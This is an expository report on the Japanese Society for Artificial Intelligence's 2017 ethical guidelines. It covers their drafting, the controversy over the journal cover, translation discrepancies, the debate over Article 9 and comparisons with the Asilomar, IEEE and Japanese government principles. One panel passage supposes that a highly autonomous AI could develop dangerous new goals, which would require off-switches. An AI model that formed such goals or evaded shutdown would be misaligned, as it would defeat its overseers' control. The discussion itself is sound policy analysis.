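# The 2017 Ethical Guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence: Reception, Influence and Comparison with the Asilomar, IEEE and Japanese Government Principles

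## What do the JSAI guidelines say, and how were they written?

The Ethical Guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) are nine short articles on how people who research and build AI should behave. JSAI is Japan's learned society for AI researchers, and its board approved the guidelines in February 2017. The guidelines are soft law, meaning published norms that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty. Eight of the articles deal with researchers, in terms that members of almost any engineering society would recognise. The ninth requires AI itself to follow the same rules if it is to become a member of society.

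JSAI's Ethics Committee, which the society set up in 2014, wrote the guidelines. The committee's slides from June 2016, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), list nine members. Five were AI researchers: Yutaka Matsuo and Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo, Toyoaki Nishida, Hideaki Takeda and Hiromitsu Hattori. Matsuo was chair by 2017. Hori, an ordinary member, helped introduce the committee in the society's journal in 2015 and spoke on the committee's public panel in May 2017. The other four members came from outside AI research: Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology as social activities, the science fiction novelist Satoshi Hase, the consultant Makoto Shiono and the science writer Katsue Nagakura.

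### The nine articles

The official English version, JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, has a preamble and then these articles:

1. Contribution to humanity. Members work for peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect basic human rights and respect cultural diversity. They remove threats to human safety when they design, develop or use AI.
2. Laws and regulations. Members respect the law on research, intellectual property and contracts. They do not damage other people's information or property, and do not use AI with the intention of harming anyone, directly or indirectly.
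3. Privacy. Members handle personal information properly and lawfully.
4. Fairness. Members recognise that AI can bring new inequality and discrimination, avoid bias when they develop it, and try to make it something everyone can use on equal terms.
5. Security. Members accept responsibility for keeping AI safe and under control, and give its users enough information.
6. Integrity. Members make no false or vague claims about AI and explain its technical limits truthfully.
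7. Accountability and social responsibility. Members check the performance and effects of what they have built, warn society if they find a danger, and try to prevent misuse. Anyone who discovers and reports misuse should suffer no loss for it.
8. Communication and self-development. Members help the public to understand AI, learn from the public's varied views of it, and keep improving their own skills.
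9. Compliance by AI itself. To become "a member or a quasi-member of society", AI "must abide by the policies described above" just as JSAI's members do.

(This Article 9 has nothing to do with Article 9 of Japan's Constitution, which renounces war.)

At a public meeting in May 2017, Ema distinguished between research ethics, AI ethics and "ethical AI". Research ethics covers the responsibilities of scientists in any field, AI ethics covers the rules for developing AI and its effects on society, and ethical AI means machines that themselves act morally. According to JSAI's English report of the meeting, she classed the guidelines as mostly research ethics. Matsuo added that Ema had put Article 9 under ethical AI, and that the technology the article presupposes did not yet exist.

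### The journal cover

The committee's origins lie in a cover of JSAI's journal, *Jinkō Chinō* ("Artificial Intelligence"). The journal had carried text and diagrams on its front for decades, but the society wanted something more inviting for the January 2014 issue. It chose a drawing of a young woman with a broom in her hand and a thick cable plugged into her back. Business Standard (2014) reported that the idea came from a public competition with about 100 entries and that the journal sold 3,000 to 3,500 copies.

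Critics called the picture sexist because it showed the robot of the future as a woman doing housework. The society apologised on 9 January, according to the news report *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014), and called the appearance of future household robots "a difficult issue" in its statement. The journal's March issue carried a special feature on the arguments, in which *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design* (Ikeda and Yamasaki, 2014) used the study of visual representation to examine the drawing. A year later, the journal published Osawa's *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design* (2015), which gave a further summary of the debate and news of a redesigned cover.

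JSAI founded the Ethics Committee in the same year as the dispute, and the sources disagree about why. James Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, calls Japan's early start on AI ethics a direct result of the cover. In his account, Ema, a JSAI member, lobbied the society during the backlash until it agreed to set up a committee. Ema told the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada in 2020 that the committee came after the controversy. Matsuo gave another reason at the May 2017 meeting, according to JSAI's detailed Japanese record, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会* (2017). He said that public attention to AI was rising and that the committee began under the society's then president, Hitoshi Matsubara. He did not mention the cover.

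Both can be true, and a society under growing public scrutiny had all the more reason to worry about an embarrassing cover. Wright's version leans partly on a talk that Ema gave in 2018, so the two are not fully independent. But somebody who sent in a comment before the 2017 meeting also took it that the committee had started from the cover problem, and asked it to sort out where freedom of expression came in. Matsuo's explanation is probably incomplete rather than wrong. (Wright also names Taiyo Fujii as the committee's novelist, where JSAI's own lists from 2016 and 2017 have Hase.)

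Wright observes that the finished guidelines do not mention sexism or gender discrimination, although an earlier version did.

### From a code to guidelines

The committee took two years to produce a text. Matsuo recalled that members argued repeatedly about what AI ethics was, and could not even agree on what AI was. They decided to start with the ethics of researchers, as a base. They also felt some pressure to publish. The June 2016 slides record a fear that people outside the field would carelessly publish something like "three laws of AI", and that the subject would become a political or marketing tool. Government bodies were by then holding their own discussions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, written in 2016, Matsuo and Nishida pointed out that JSAI had started first, followed by a group under the communications ministry's research institute in 2015 and a Cabinet Office advisory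 board in May 2016.

The committee presented its draft on 6 June 2016, at an open discussion during the society's annual conference. JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), or "Code of Ethics for AI Researchers (Draft)", had ten articles and was in several ways more demanding than the 2017 text. It covered everyone who researches or develops AI, including people outside JSAI, all of whom were to swear to comply with it. It ruled out discrimination by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability. The 2017 text keeps the commitment not to discriminate but drops the list, and with it the only reference to sex.

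The final version dropped other clauses altogether. Under the draft, a researcher who unintentionally harmed someone should repair or at least reduce the damage. Breaking into other people's systems or data counted as harm. A researcher who came across misuse of AI had to demand an explanation from the person responsible and, if it was inadequate, take steps to stop the misuse. The draft also had an article on "enlightening" society, under which researchers should speak up for what they believed to be correct whenever the public had the wrong idea about AI. The final version replaced this with a dialogue in which members also learn from society. This change at least seems to make the article more courteous as well as less demanding.

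The draft had no equivalent of Article 9. One odd phrase in its privacy article went in that direction, saying that both researchers and "systems containing AI" respect the privacy of others. Nishida told the 2017 meeting that he had pushed for Article 9, partly for the practical reason that AI was beginning to make decisions about people's lives and property.

Shun Tutiya, a professor from outside the committee, was a panelist at the June 2016 discussion. In his slides, *「人工知能の倫理」* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence") (Tutiya, 2016), he argued that AI researchers could not yet talk about the ethics of AI because they had not settled their own responsibilities to society. He therefore considered a code indispensable. He compared it to the Hippocratic oath, saying that the profession needed to declare that it was not a cult. He also thought the articles overlapped and needed tidying,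 and he advised the society not to promise what it could not do.

According to JSAI's list of announcements, the committee put the draft online the next day and on 30 June published replies to the comments from the meeting. It then took comments from ethics specialists and the journal's editors, and finished a revised version in December 2016. Matsuo told the May 2017 meeting that getting the guidelines out had been really hard, that people had objected to the wording, and that the board had at one point voted the text down, though he did not say when. He also mentioned further changes after the December version, in response to comments from the board and others. JSAI announced the board's approval on 28 February 2017.

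Takeda said that, after discussion, the board had changed "should" in the draft to "strive to" so that the articles would not become duties. The name had also been softened, from a code (*kōryō*) to guidelines (*shishin*). Matsuo assured the audience that the guidelines placed no constraint on research and that JSAI was a free place. Nishida was less comfortable with this. He did not expect regulation to follow, but he thought that researchers should think about more than papers and business, and that a guideline that constrained nobody in any sense was not quite right.

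The final Japanese text, JSAI's *人工知能学会 倫理指針*, softened only some of the obligations. Members still "must" respect the law and warn about potential dangers, and they still have a duty to handle personal information properly, but they now only have to strive to remove threats to humanity.

### Two texts in two languages

The official English version does not reflect much of this softening. The table compares some clauses of the June 2016 draft with the final Japanese and English texts. The Japanese is translated literally.

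| Clause | Draft, June 2016 | Final Japanese text | Official English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' commitment (preamble) | swear to comply | endeavour to act with these as their guide | "shall undertake and comply" |
| Threats to human safety (Article 1) | must eliminate | strive to eliminate | "need to eliminate" |
| Technical limits of AI (Article 6) | have a duty to explain | explain | "are obliged to explain" |
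| People who report misuse (Article 7) | must not suffer for it | members strive to see that they do not suffer | "there shall be no loss suffered" |
| AI as a member of society (Article 9) | no such article | must be able to comply | "must abide" |

In the first four rows, the English is closer to the society's abandoned draft than to the text its board approved. The Japanese Article 1 also protects human rights "and dignity", while the English and the draft mention only basic human rights. The English heading of Article 7 includes "accountability", which was an article heading in the draft but is missing from the final Japanese heading. Judging from the wording alone, the most likely explanation is that the translators worked from an intermediate version, perhaps the one of December 2016, and that nobody updated the translation to include the later changes.

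Whatever the cause, foreign readers read a stricter text than Japanese members did. The difference matters most for Article 9. "Must be able to comply" tests capacity, so an AI that could not keep to the guidelines would not qualify as a member of society. "Must abide" reads more like an order to the machine, which raises the question of how a machine could obey it.

### What the committee wanted

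In the committee's statement accompanying the approval, Matsuo (2017) described the guidelines as a preliminary policy to help the society begin a dialogue with the public. He wrote that they were a matter of "expressing what is obvious", namely that JSAI does research for the benefit of society. He quoted Tutiya's remark that the public worried about what AI researchers might do, and that it was important to make known "that they are not mad scientists". The committee wanted Article 9 to start a debate about what it would mean for AI to belong to society.

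The committee did not intend to enforce the guidelines either. Matsuo wrote that there was "no pressing plan" for a system to check whether papers submitted to the society, or particular research projects, conformed to them. The committee would look at the text again if most of the public and the members wanted a practical procedure. A member therefore risked no legal penalty for ignoring the guidelines in 2017 and, as far as the committee's plans went, no penalty from JSAI.

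This report compares the JSAI guidelines with three other documents. The Asilomar Principles are 23 principles for AI that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, distilled from dozens of earlier documents and published in January 2017. Ethically Aligned Design is a much longer guide to the ethics of autonomous systems from the IEEE, the international engineering association. Its first version, published in December 2016, was 138 pages long, and later versions followed in December 2017 and March 2019. The Japanese government adopted its own Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019.

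## How were the guidelines received in Japan and abroad?

The fullest reactions to the guidelines come from two public meetings, held at JSAI's annual conferences in June 2016 and May 2017. Later academic papers mostly mention them in passing, though Wright's article is the main exception.

### First reactions in Japan

Tutiya, the professor who spoke as an outside panelist in 2016, was a friendly critic. He argued in his slides that a code was indispensable not only because AI researchers had not yet settled their responsibilities, but also because they are only one part of a society that contains AI. He said they should therefore show that they understand the ethics of ordinary citizens and are willing to present their expertise in a way others can follow. He accordingly classed four of the draft's ten articles (on harm, law, privacy and fairness) as duties of any citizen and five as duties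 of an expert.

Tutiya also wanted a "meta clause", under which researchers would follow the code and get others to follow it. The committee instead softened the members' own commitment, and the final Japanese text does not call for them to hold colleagues to the code. Tutiya also thought the code could be rearranged around the special character of AI. Beside this point he noted "the machine question", the title of David Gunkel's 2012 book on the moral standing of machines. The committee later added Article 9, which deals with that subject, although Nishida and Matsuo gave other reasons for the article.

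(Matsuo later quoted Tutiya's remark about mad scientists. Wright attributes it to a member of the committee, but the committee's 2016 list does not include Tutiya.)

About half of the audience in May 2017 came from outside the society. The committee had invited comments through an online form, and the moderators, Ema and Nagakura, read them out. The table lists the main comments with the replies from JSAI's detailed Japanese record.

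| Comment | Reply at the meeting |
|---|---|
| There is nothing on dual use, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses | Hori: any AI technology could have military uses, so researchers should try to foresee misuse. Matsuo hoped to discuss security in future |
| The text may confuse present and future AI | Matsuo agreed that it mixed them, and wanted people first to understand the present state of the technology |
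| Do the guidelines limit members' research? | Matsuo: no |
| Legal scholars and ethics specialists should take part, as they do at the IEEE | None |
| The text is too hard to understand, and eight items are too many | None |
| The committee should talk to JSAI's own members, not only to society | None |
| The committee started from the cover problem, so it should sort out freedom of expression | None |
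| Could the committee publish a more concrete Q&A? | None |

The complaint about lawyers and ethicists was fair. The committee's nine members included no legal scholar or ethics specialist, although it had asked ethics specialists to comment on its draft. In its report on a November 2017 symposium, *第13回技術倫理協議会公開シンポジウム報告書*, the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies (2017) also called for engineers to discuss AI principles and ethical guidelines with scholars from the humanities and social sciences.

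The question about limits on research got the most attention. Nishida distinguished between constraints that an institution imposes and those that researchers hold in their own minds, and he wanted the guidelines to be at least the second kind. Takeda came closest to proposing a rule. He suggested that if the next generation of AI research did need a constraint, it might be that researchers identify and assess the possible social effects of what they make, including the bad ones.

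Two Japanese scholars with good reason to be interested in the guidelines said little about them. One was Minao Kukita (2017), a philosopher at Nagoya University, who surveyed work on AI ethics in the United States, Europe and Japan in *人工知能の倫理：何が問題なのか* ("The Ethics of AI: What Are the Problems?"), a report for the communications ministry's conference on AI. The Ethics Committee comes last in his list of Japanese activities, in a short paragraph that names the nine articles and dates them to March 2017, a month too late. He does not comment on Article 9 there, although he had just co-written an introduction to ethics whose first part is about whether robots can have morality. He concluded that the government was leading the discussion of AI safety in Japan, and that academia and non-governmental organisations were doing nothing on a very large scale.

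Hirofumi Ito (2018), a law professor at Aichi University, cites the guidelines only in a footnote of *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"). His general argument partly supports them, since he says that law depends on state power and stops at national borders, whereas scientists can agree on shared ethics across borders without waiting for a legislature. But he warns that if a few engineers or members of an elite write the ethics that control AI and ignore the views of ordinary people, the result will be undemocratic. He does not direct this warning at JSAI, but it is close to the concerns of the May 2017 commenters. Ito also discusses a future in which AI makes its own ethical judgements, which he calls "e-ethics", but does not mention that JSAI had just published an article on the subject.

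### The argument over Article 9

The longest discussion of Article 9 took place on the same evening in May 2017. The committee's guest was Danit Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of the IEEE initiative behind Ethically Aligned Design. She began by praising the guidelines for holding researchers and the technology itself to the same high standard, which she thought was revolutionary, however obvious it seemed. She also admired the commitment to learn from society as well as talk to it, which she considered unique, and the attempt to build a community of developers open to outsiders. She said that AI researchers lacked humility.

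Then she raised three doubts, all about Article 9:

- What would it mean for a technology to comply with the same standards as people? Much about human intelligence is still unexplained. Gal asked whether it was good to build AI that imitates humans, and how people could build something they did not understand.
- Was there a double standard? People produce the data and write the algorithms, so how can they hold the AI responsible for its decisions?
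- What standing should AI have? It could be an equal member of society, a kind of servant, or something superior that makes decisions beyond human ability.

Matsuo answered first. He said the Japanese public has little resistance to robots because Japan has long had images of people living alongside them, such as the cartoon robot Astro Boy, and a tradition of gods in countless things. He then explained that Article 9 was meant to start a debate by making readers wonder whether such a thing was possible, and so begin to think about technology and ethics.

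The cultural point may explain why the article seemed natural to its drafters, but it does not explain how a machine could comply. Wright notes that AI researchers often make this kind of argument about Japan and that some scholars dispute it. The second point is more candid, but it also makes the article very hard to criticise because every objection counts as a success.

Nishida expanded on his practical reason for the article, using the examples of self-driving cars and financial trading. He argued that people need some way to understand such systems and prevent harmful ones, but the social and legal wisdom they have built up concerns dealings between humans. He therefore saw a point in giving AI a place in society or in law, somewhat as the law does for corporations.

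The novelist Hase considered Article 9 provisional, reasoning that the human standard is the highest available at present because nobody can specify anything more ethical than a human being. On this view, the society might have to rewrite the article if AI became more ethical than people, or if research exposed serious errors in human thinking that AI could avoid.

Hori declined to describe AI as an equal, a servant or a superior. He said the committee made no claim about this and that society at large should agree on the answer. He read the article as a question about what people should consider if somebody created an AI that could become a member of society.

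He then asked Gal what she meant by a double standard. She replied that people expect a machine to be rational and moral and to bear responsibility as a person does, though no machine can yet do so. She said that if the guidelines were to treat AI as a member of society, they had to give it duties and responsibilities, and she suspected the committee had not thought about that.

After Nishida predicted that AI would in the long run become more like a partner, Gal asked whether people would then give it freedom of expression and the freedom to make its own decisions. Nishida favoured freedom of expression because the AI might have better ideas than people, but he did not know whether humans would keep the final decision. Hase said that an AI that could not communicate and account for its actions could hardly have the same rights as humans.

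Hiroshi Yamakawa, a panelist from the company Dwango who also led a non-profit working on general-purpose AI, approached the problem as an engineer. He said that a highly autonomous AI could develop new goals, some of them dangerous. Engineers would therefore need off-switches at several levels and ways to detect dangerous goals and stop them from forming. He said this led back to the problem in Article 9 of how to give AI something like human ethics.

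The panel only partly answered Gal's questions. Its reply about rights was fairly clear, but gave only the personal opinions of two members. It answered about half of her question on responsibility. The comparison with corporations is useful because a company can owe duties and pay damages without being human, but a company has assets, and Nishida did not explain who would pay for an AI's mistakes. Hori's refusal to decide the standing of AI was modest and reasonable, though a little odd for a society that had just published a condition for AI membership. Nobody really addressed whether it was wise to make AI resemble people.

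The difficulty may have been partly linguistic, if Gal was working from the stricter English version of Article 9. Under the Japanese wording, a machine that cannot bear responsibility does not qualify, which is a simple reply to her point about responsibility. Hase's condition is close to this, but there is no record of anyone pointing out the difference in wording.

Readers abroad received an abridged version of the debate. JSAI's detailed English report omits the panel session, and its English summary leaves out Hase's remark about rewriting the article and Hori's view that society should decide. The summary includes Nishida's suggestion without naming him, as the opinion that AI "needed to be recognized as legal persona", which is stronger than what he said in Japanese. Like the English version of the guidelines, the summary made the committee look bolder than it was.

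### Did the guidelines only reassure the public?

Wright has made the most serious criticism of the guidelines. In his account, the society published a sexist picture and then responded as though the public had misunderstood it. He sees this as a "deficit model", the assumption that people object to science because they know too little about it. He also suspects that Article 9 is convenient. The committee's statement on the guidelines referred to Astro Boy and to Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who invented the "laws of robotics", and Wright argues that such talk of future machines distracts from present harms, including discrimination against women in the AI field. He concludes that the committee's approach was mainly a way to reassure people and "smooth the way for public acceptance of AI technologies".

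The charge of reassurance is hard to deny, because Matsuo's own explanation of the guidelines comes to much the same thing.

The deficit model fits less well, because it describes the 2016 draft, with its article on enlightening the public, much better than the text the board approved. The final preamble requires researchers to listen to the various voices in society and learn from them humbly, which was one of the points Gal praised. The committee's statement of its purpose gives equal weight to the positive and negative effects of AI. Wright quotes the lines about mad scientists and stating the obvious but does not discuss this part of the preamble or the statement of purpose.

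Wright is literally right about sexism, although Article 4 deals with discrimination and could apply to an AI system that treats women unfairly. The critics of 2014 objected to how AI researchers pictured their work, and Wright adds the concern that men overwhelmingly dominated the society and its leadership. The guidelines have nothing specific on either point. This is the strongest part of his case, because the society had promised to learn from the public but left out a very clear lesson the public had already given it. When a comment at the 2017 meeting brought up the cover, none of the panelists responded to it.

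But this omission was common at the time. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of various organisations' AI guidelines, found that most of them largely omitted the lack of diversity among the people who build AI. The omission was harder to excuse in JSAI's guidelines than in most others because of how its committee began.

Only Article 9 of the guidelines concerns machines that do not yet exist. The other eight articles apply to members' current work. The criticism that discussing the future distracts from the present fits the meeting better than the text, because the panel spent much of its time on the rights and responsibilities of hypothetical machines.

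### Attention abroad

Foreign organisations noticed the guidelines quickly. The 2017 meeting included video messages from John Havens, who directed the IEEE initiative, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. At the end, Matsuo said he was very glad that they and Gal had praised the text. JSAI left the meeting with an understanding that it would work with both organisations. The website of South Korea's National Institute for Bioethics Policy has a Korean translation of the committee's February 2017 statement.

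The guidelines also appear in the best-known survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. For this survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents and counted how many mentioned each value. Four of the documents are Japanese: the JSAI guidelines, Sony's guidelines, the communications ministry's draft for AI developers and a report by a government advisory board. This put Japan third, behind the United States with 20 and the United Kingdom with 14.

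A survey of this kind is poorly suited to showing what was unusual about JSAI's text. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of the documents under eleven values, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. The first eight JSAI articles fit easily into these, but there is no category for a duty that falls on the AI itself. Translation may also have affected the count. The survey lists the guidelines under their English title, and the English version lacks the Japanese version's reference to human dignity. If the researchers relied on the English, they will have missed an example of one of the rarer values, which they found in only 13 documents.

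Jecker and Nakazawa (2022) built on this survey in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*. They divide the eleven values into two groups. The first contains the five that appear in most of the documents: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Jecker and Nakazawa call these precautionary and associate them with the West, where robots in fiction have tended to rebel, starting with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1921. The other six, which include beneficence, trust and solidarity, are about the good that technology can do. They associate these with Japan, where fictional robots are typically friendly, like Astro Boy. They cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 65% of people in Japan thought AI had been good for society, compared with 47% in the United States. They argue that international guidance reflects mainly Western values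 and that Japanese optimism should help to correct it.

The paper never mentions or cites the JSAI guidelines, though one would expect them to be central evidence. It bases its account of Japanese values largely on popular culture, religion and the government's "Moonshot" research goals, which include robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people.

The guidelines would have complicated Jecker and Nakazawa's argument. Privacy, fairness, security and social responsibility each have their own article, and members must also explain the limits of AI truthfully. Much of this Japanese text would therefore count as Western under their classification. Article 1, with its commitment to peace and welfare, is on the optimistic side. Article 9 perhaps is too, since it presents AI as a possible member of society, though only on a condition. Japanese AI researchers wrote this fairly cautious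 document for themselves, which suggests that the division between a careful West and a hopeful Japan is too simple.

The guidelines seem to have received little attention more recently. Wright's November 2023 article appears to be the latest extended discussion, and Wright uses them mainly to introduce a longer account of government policy.

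## How do they differ from the Asilomar, IEEE and Japanese government principles?

Only the JSAI guidelines were written by a professional society for its own members. The other three documents have wider audiences, which explains much of what JSAI left out.

### How the other three came about

The Future of Life Institute drew up the Asilomar Principles around a conference at Asilomar, California. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. Before the meeting, the organisers made a first list from existing reports and surveyed the attendees for improvements. Small groups then reworked the list at the conference, sometimes producing rival versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final 23 principles each had the support of at least 90% of the participants, which is a high threshold but shows agreement only among the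 people at the conference.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Most are a single sentence long. More than 5,700 people have signed it.

The IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public comment. More than a hundred people wrote it in committees, one for each of its eight sections, on subjects from personal data to law. Each section lists "issues" and "candidate recommendations", so called because they were not final. The IEEE stated that the document was neither a code of conduct nor a formal position, and admitted that most of its contributors came from North America and Europe. By the second version, the initiative had several hundred participants from six continents. The First Edition, published in March 2019,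 has eight general principles and eleven chapters, and is 294 pages long according to the news site Tech Monitor.

A council under Japan's Cabinet Office wrote the government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* and published them after a public consultation. The document runs to more than 4,000 words in English. It begins with three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then describes how Japan should change to become an "AI-Ready Society", before setting out seven principles on human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness (with accountability and transparency) and innovation. A short final clause leaves developers and businesses to write their own, more detailed principles.

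| | JSAI guidelines | Asilomar Principles | Ethically Aligned Design | Social Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | JSAI members | Mainly researchers, developers and funders, seldom named | Anyone who researches, designs, makes or publicises AI; in 2019 also governments and the public | Society, especially lawmakers and ministries |
| Binding force | None, and no checks planned | None; people sign voluntarily | None, but it feeds into IEEE standards | None, but meant to shape government policy |
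| Status of AI | Possible member of society, on a condition | An open question for research | Property that should follow social norms (2019) | A tool |
| Long-term or catastrophic risk | No specific clause | Five principles on longer-term issues | A section in 2016, left out in 2019 | No clause on catastrophic risk from AI |
| Weapons | No specific clause | Avoid an arms race | A section in 2016, left out in 2019 | None |
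| Fairness | An article on bias, discrimination and equal use | Shared benefits, but nothing on bias | Bias as a design problem | A principle against discrimination and one on fair competition |

The JSAI guidelines are stronger on fairness than the Asilomar Principles. Article 4 directly covers biased and discriminatory systems, which the Asilomar Principles do not mention, though they call for AI's benefits and wealth to reach as many people as possible. The Social Principles are more explicit than either, naming race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs and religion as grounds on which AI must not discriminate. JSAI's Ethics Committee had cut a similar list from its own draft.

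The Asilomar Principles go much further on long-term risk than JSAI's general duties to keep AI safe and under control. Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and Principle 22 for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed the principles, agreed with Principle 19, which warns against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities. But he told the Future of Life Institute that it seemed to imply an immediate danger, and that this distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. Wright makes a similar complaint about JSAI's Article 9.

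The Social Principles also open with threats to the survival of humankind, but those threats are environmental damage, inequality and resource depletion. They present AI as a key technology for rescuing society from them.

### Ema's three categories

Ema took her distinction between research ethics, AI ethics and ethical AI from neuroethics, which separates the ethics of neuroscience from the neuroscience of ethics. According to JSAI, she said in her May 2017 talk that the Asilomar and IEEE documents dealt broadly with AI ethics and also mentioned ethical AI, "such as Artificial General Intelligence" (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They therefore needed lawyers and funders as well as engineers to take part, whereas JSAI's text mostly concerned researchers.

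This describes the documents' emphasis reasonably well. The JSAI articles on law, privacy, integrity, social responsibility and self-development could apply to chemists with only small changes. But the articles on fairness and security belong as much to AI ethics as to research ethics, and Article 9 belongs to ethical AI, as Ema recognised. The JSAI guidelines therefore cover all three categories, though thinly. The other two documents also contain some research ethics. Under Asilomar Principle 5, for example, rival teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

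Ema's example is doubtful. An artificial general intelligence with no morals of its own could be safe because its makers control it tightly, and a very limited care robot might follow moral rules. Most of the Asilomar principles on advanced AI concern caution and control, not how a moral machine should behave. Principle 10, on aligning AI with human values, is a better example of what she meant.

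### Is there another Article 9?

No Asilomar principle matches Article 9. Principle 10 comes closest, but under it highly autonomous systems "should be designed so that" their goals and behaviour align with human values, which puts the duty on the designer. The Future of Life Institute left open what "legal and ethical status" AI should have, listing it among the questions that research funding should cover. Hori similarly said that society should decide.

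The IEEE came much closer to JSAI's Article 9. Its 2016 section on weapons says professional codes have a loophole because they fail to hold the "artifacts and agents" that members create "to the same values and standards that the members themselves are held to", so far as this is possible. This is very nearly the same requirement, and even the qualification resembles JSAI's wording that AI "must be able to comply". The IEEE published the passage about eleven weeks before JSAI announced its guidelines, and JSAI's draft of June 2016 had no such article. The JSAI committee could have borrowed the idea, but there is no record that it did, and Nishida gave his own reasons for the article.

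The IEEE proposed a different remedy, however. It wanted professional codes to make members answerable for what they release into the world. A passage in the First Edition has the same conditional form as Article 9: if machines take part in human communities as "quasi-autonomous agents", people must expect them to follow the community's social and moral norms. Yet the IEEE also states there that AI systems should come under property law, whereas JSAI's guidelines allow that AI might become a member of society.

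Ema and Wright both call Article 9 unique. Its offer of membership seems to be unique among these four documents, but at least one of the others shares the idea of holding machines to their makers' standards.

The Social Principles, by contrast, describe AI as a "technologically advanced tool" and state that people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, compares how China, Japan and South Korea are moving along a spectrum between AI as a tool and AI as a partner. Gal argues that the Social Principles are moving towards the tool end, while Japanese society "actively seeks and creates partner-like AI and robots".

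The evidence for the second half includes friendly cartoon robots, religious rites for broken Aibo robot dogs, and the humanoid robot Pepper, which its maker marketed as a friend or sibling. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Heath, 2020), a summary of Gal's chapter, attributes the official move towards treating AI as a tool to an effort to keep in line with international discussion.

The wording of the Social Principles supports Gal's view, although one line describes people evolving "together with AI development". The evidence about society is weaker, since a company's marketing shows what it hopes to sell, not necessarily what people want. The JSAI guidelines don't fit neatly into a contrast between policy and society. Article 9 is a formal rule that leans towards partnership, but it came from a learned society, not the state. Its difference from the Social Principles may therefore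 reflect who wrote each document more than a change of opinion in Japan.

### Binding force and the Japanese workshops

All four documents are soft law. At the May 2017 meeting, Shiono asked Gal whether Ethically Aligned Design was binding on researchers. According to JSAI, she replied, "in short no, but in a longer answer, yes".

The IEEE also publishes technical standards, and one stated aim of its 2016 draft was to supply recommendations for them. A committee identifies an issue and proposes a recommendation. The IEEE can then put the subject through its formal standards process, where a working group turns it into a procedure that a company can follow. By December 2016 the IEEE had approved three such projects: P7000, on dealing with ethical concerns during system design, P7001, on transparency, and P7002, on data privacy. Companies don't have to adopt these standards, but customers may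 ask for them, and a company that claims to follow one has specific requirements to meet.

Neither JSAI nor the Asilomar Principles had such machinery, though the Asilomar Principles did win some political support. According to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the state unanimously adopted legislation supporting them in August 2018. This support did not legally require anyone to follow the principles.

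In the weeks before the May 2017 meeting, Ema and Nagakura ran workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo where Japanese researchers and officials could comment on the IEEE draft. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) ("Comments from Participants") lists the comments by profession but without names. Of the 44 participants, 23 were academics, almost evenly split between computing and the humanities and social sciences. The rest came from public bodies, industry, the media and elsewhere. The organisers planned to take the comments to an IEEE meeting in Texas that June.

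Much of the discussion was about why any engineer would comply. Sceptics said that engineers had no incentive to take part, and that industry would stay away from a document that contained only restrictions. Others thought that an official seal of approval would make work with clients easier. One industry participant pointed out that a strict standard could even help a company if no other company could meet it.

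A computer scientist said that publishing guidelines had increased JSAI's own responsibilities, but that it would be hard to build a system in which, for example, the journal's editors checked compliance. This difficulty is a practical reason for the committee's decision not to plan any checks.

Participants also wanted to know whom the draft was for. One asked the IEEE to separate the ethics AI should have from the ethics its developers should have, which is close to Ema's distinction.

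They disagreed about the section on artificial general intelligence. Some felt that mentioning it at all turned the document into talk about the future and left it without practical force. One replied that the other sections were not really specific to AI, and another complained that the section on general intelligence was too short-sighted and should have said more about truly human-like machines.

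The First Edition left out both this section and the one on weapons, which had also drawn criticism in Japan. The IEEE said only that it could not include the chapters "for timing reasons" and that their committees were still at work. This explanation does not show that the workshops influenced the decision.

### Weapons

The JSAI guidelines do not use the word "weapon". Only their general clauses on peace, harm and misuse apply to weapons. Hori's advice on military uses, which was to try to foresee misuse, was no more specific.

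At the May 2017 meeting, Shiono also asked Gal how people abroad were discussing autonomous weapons and how far engineers should be involved. Gal answered that such weapons already existed and that engineers should consider how others might misuse their work. She then pointed to JSAI's clause on misuse and asked the panel, "even if you could develop this kind of technology, should you?" According to JSAI's English summary, the panelists replied in general terms. One said engineers should think about good uses. Others objected that nobody can tell in advance what is good, so researchers should imagine the social effects as best they can, perhaps with some system for assessing misuse.

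Asilomar Principle 18 is more direct but very brief: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It concerns competition, mainly between states, and gives a researcher no guidance on whether to work on a particular weapon. It has not been easy to act on, either. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty.

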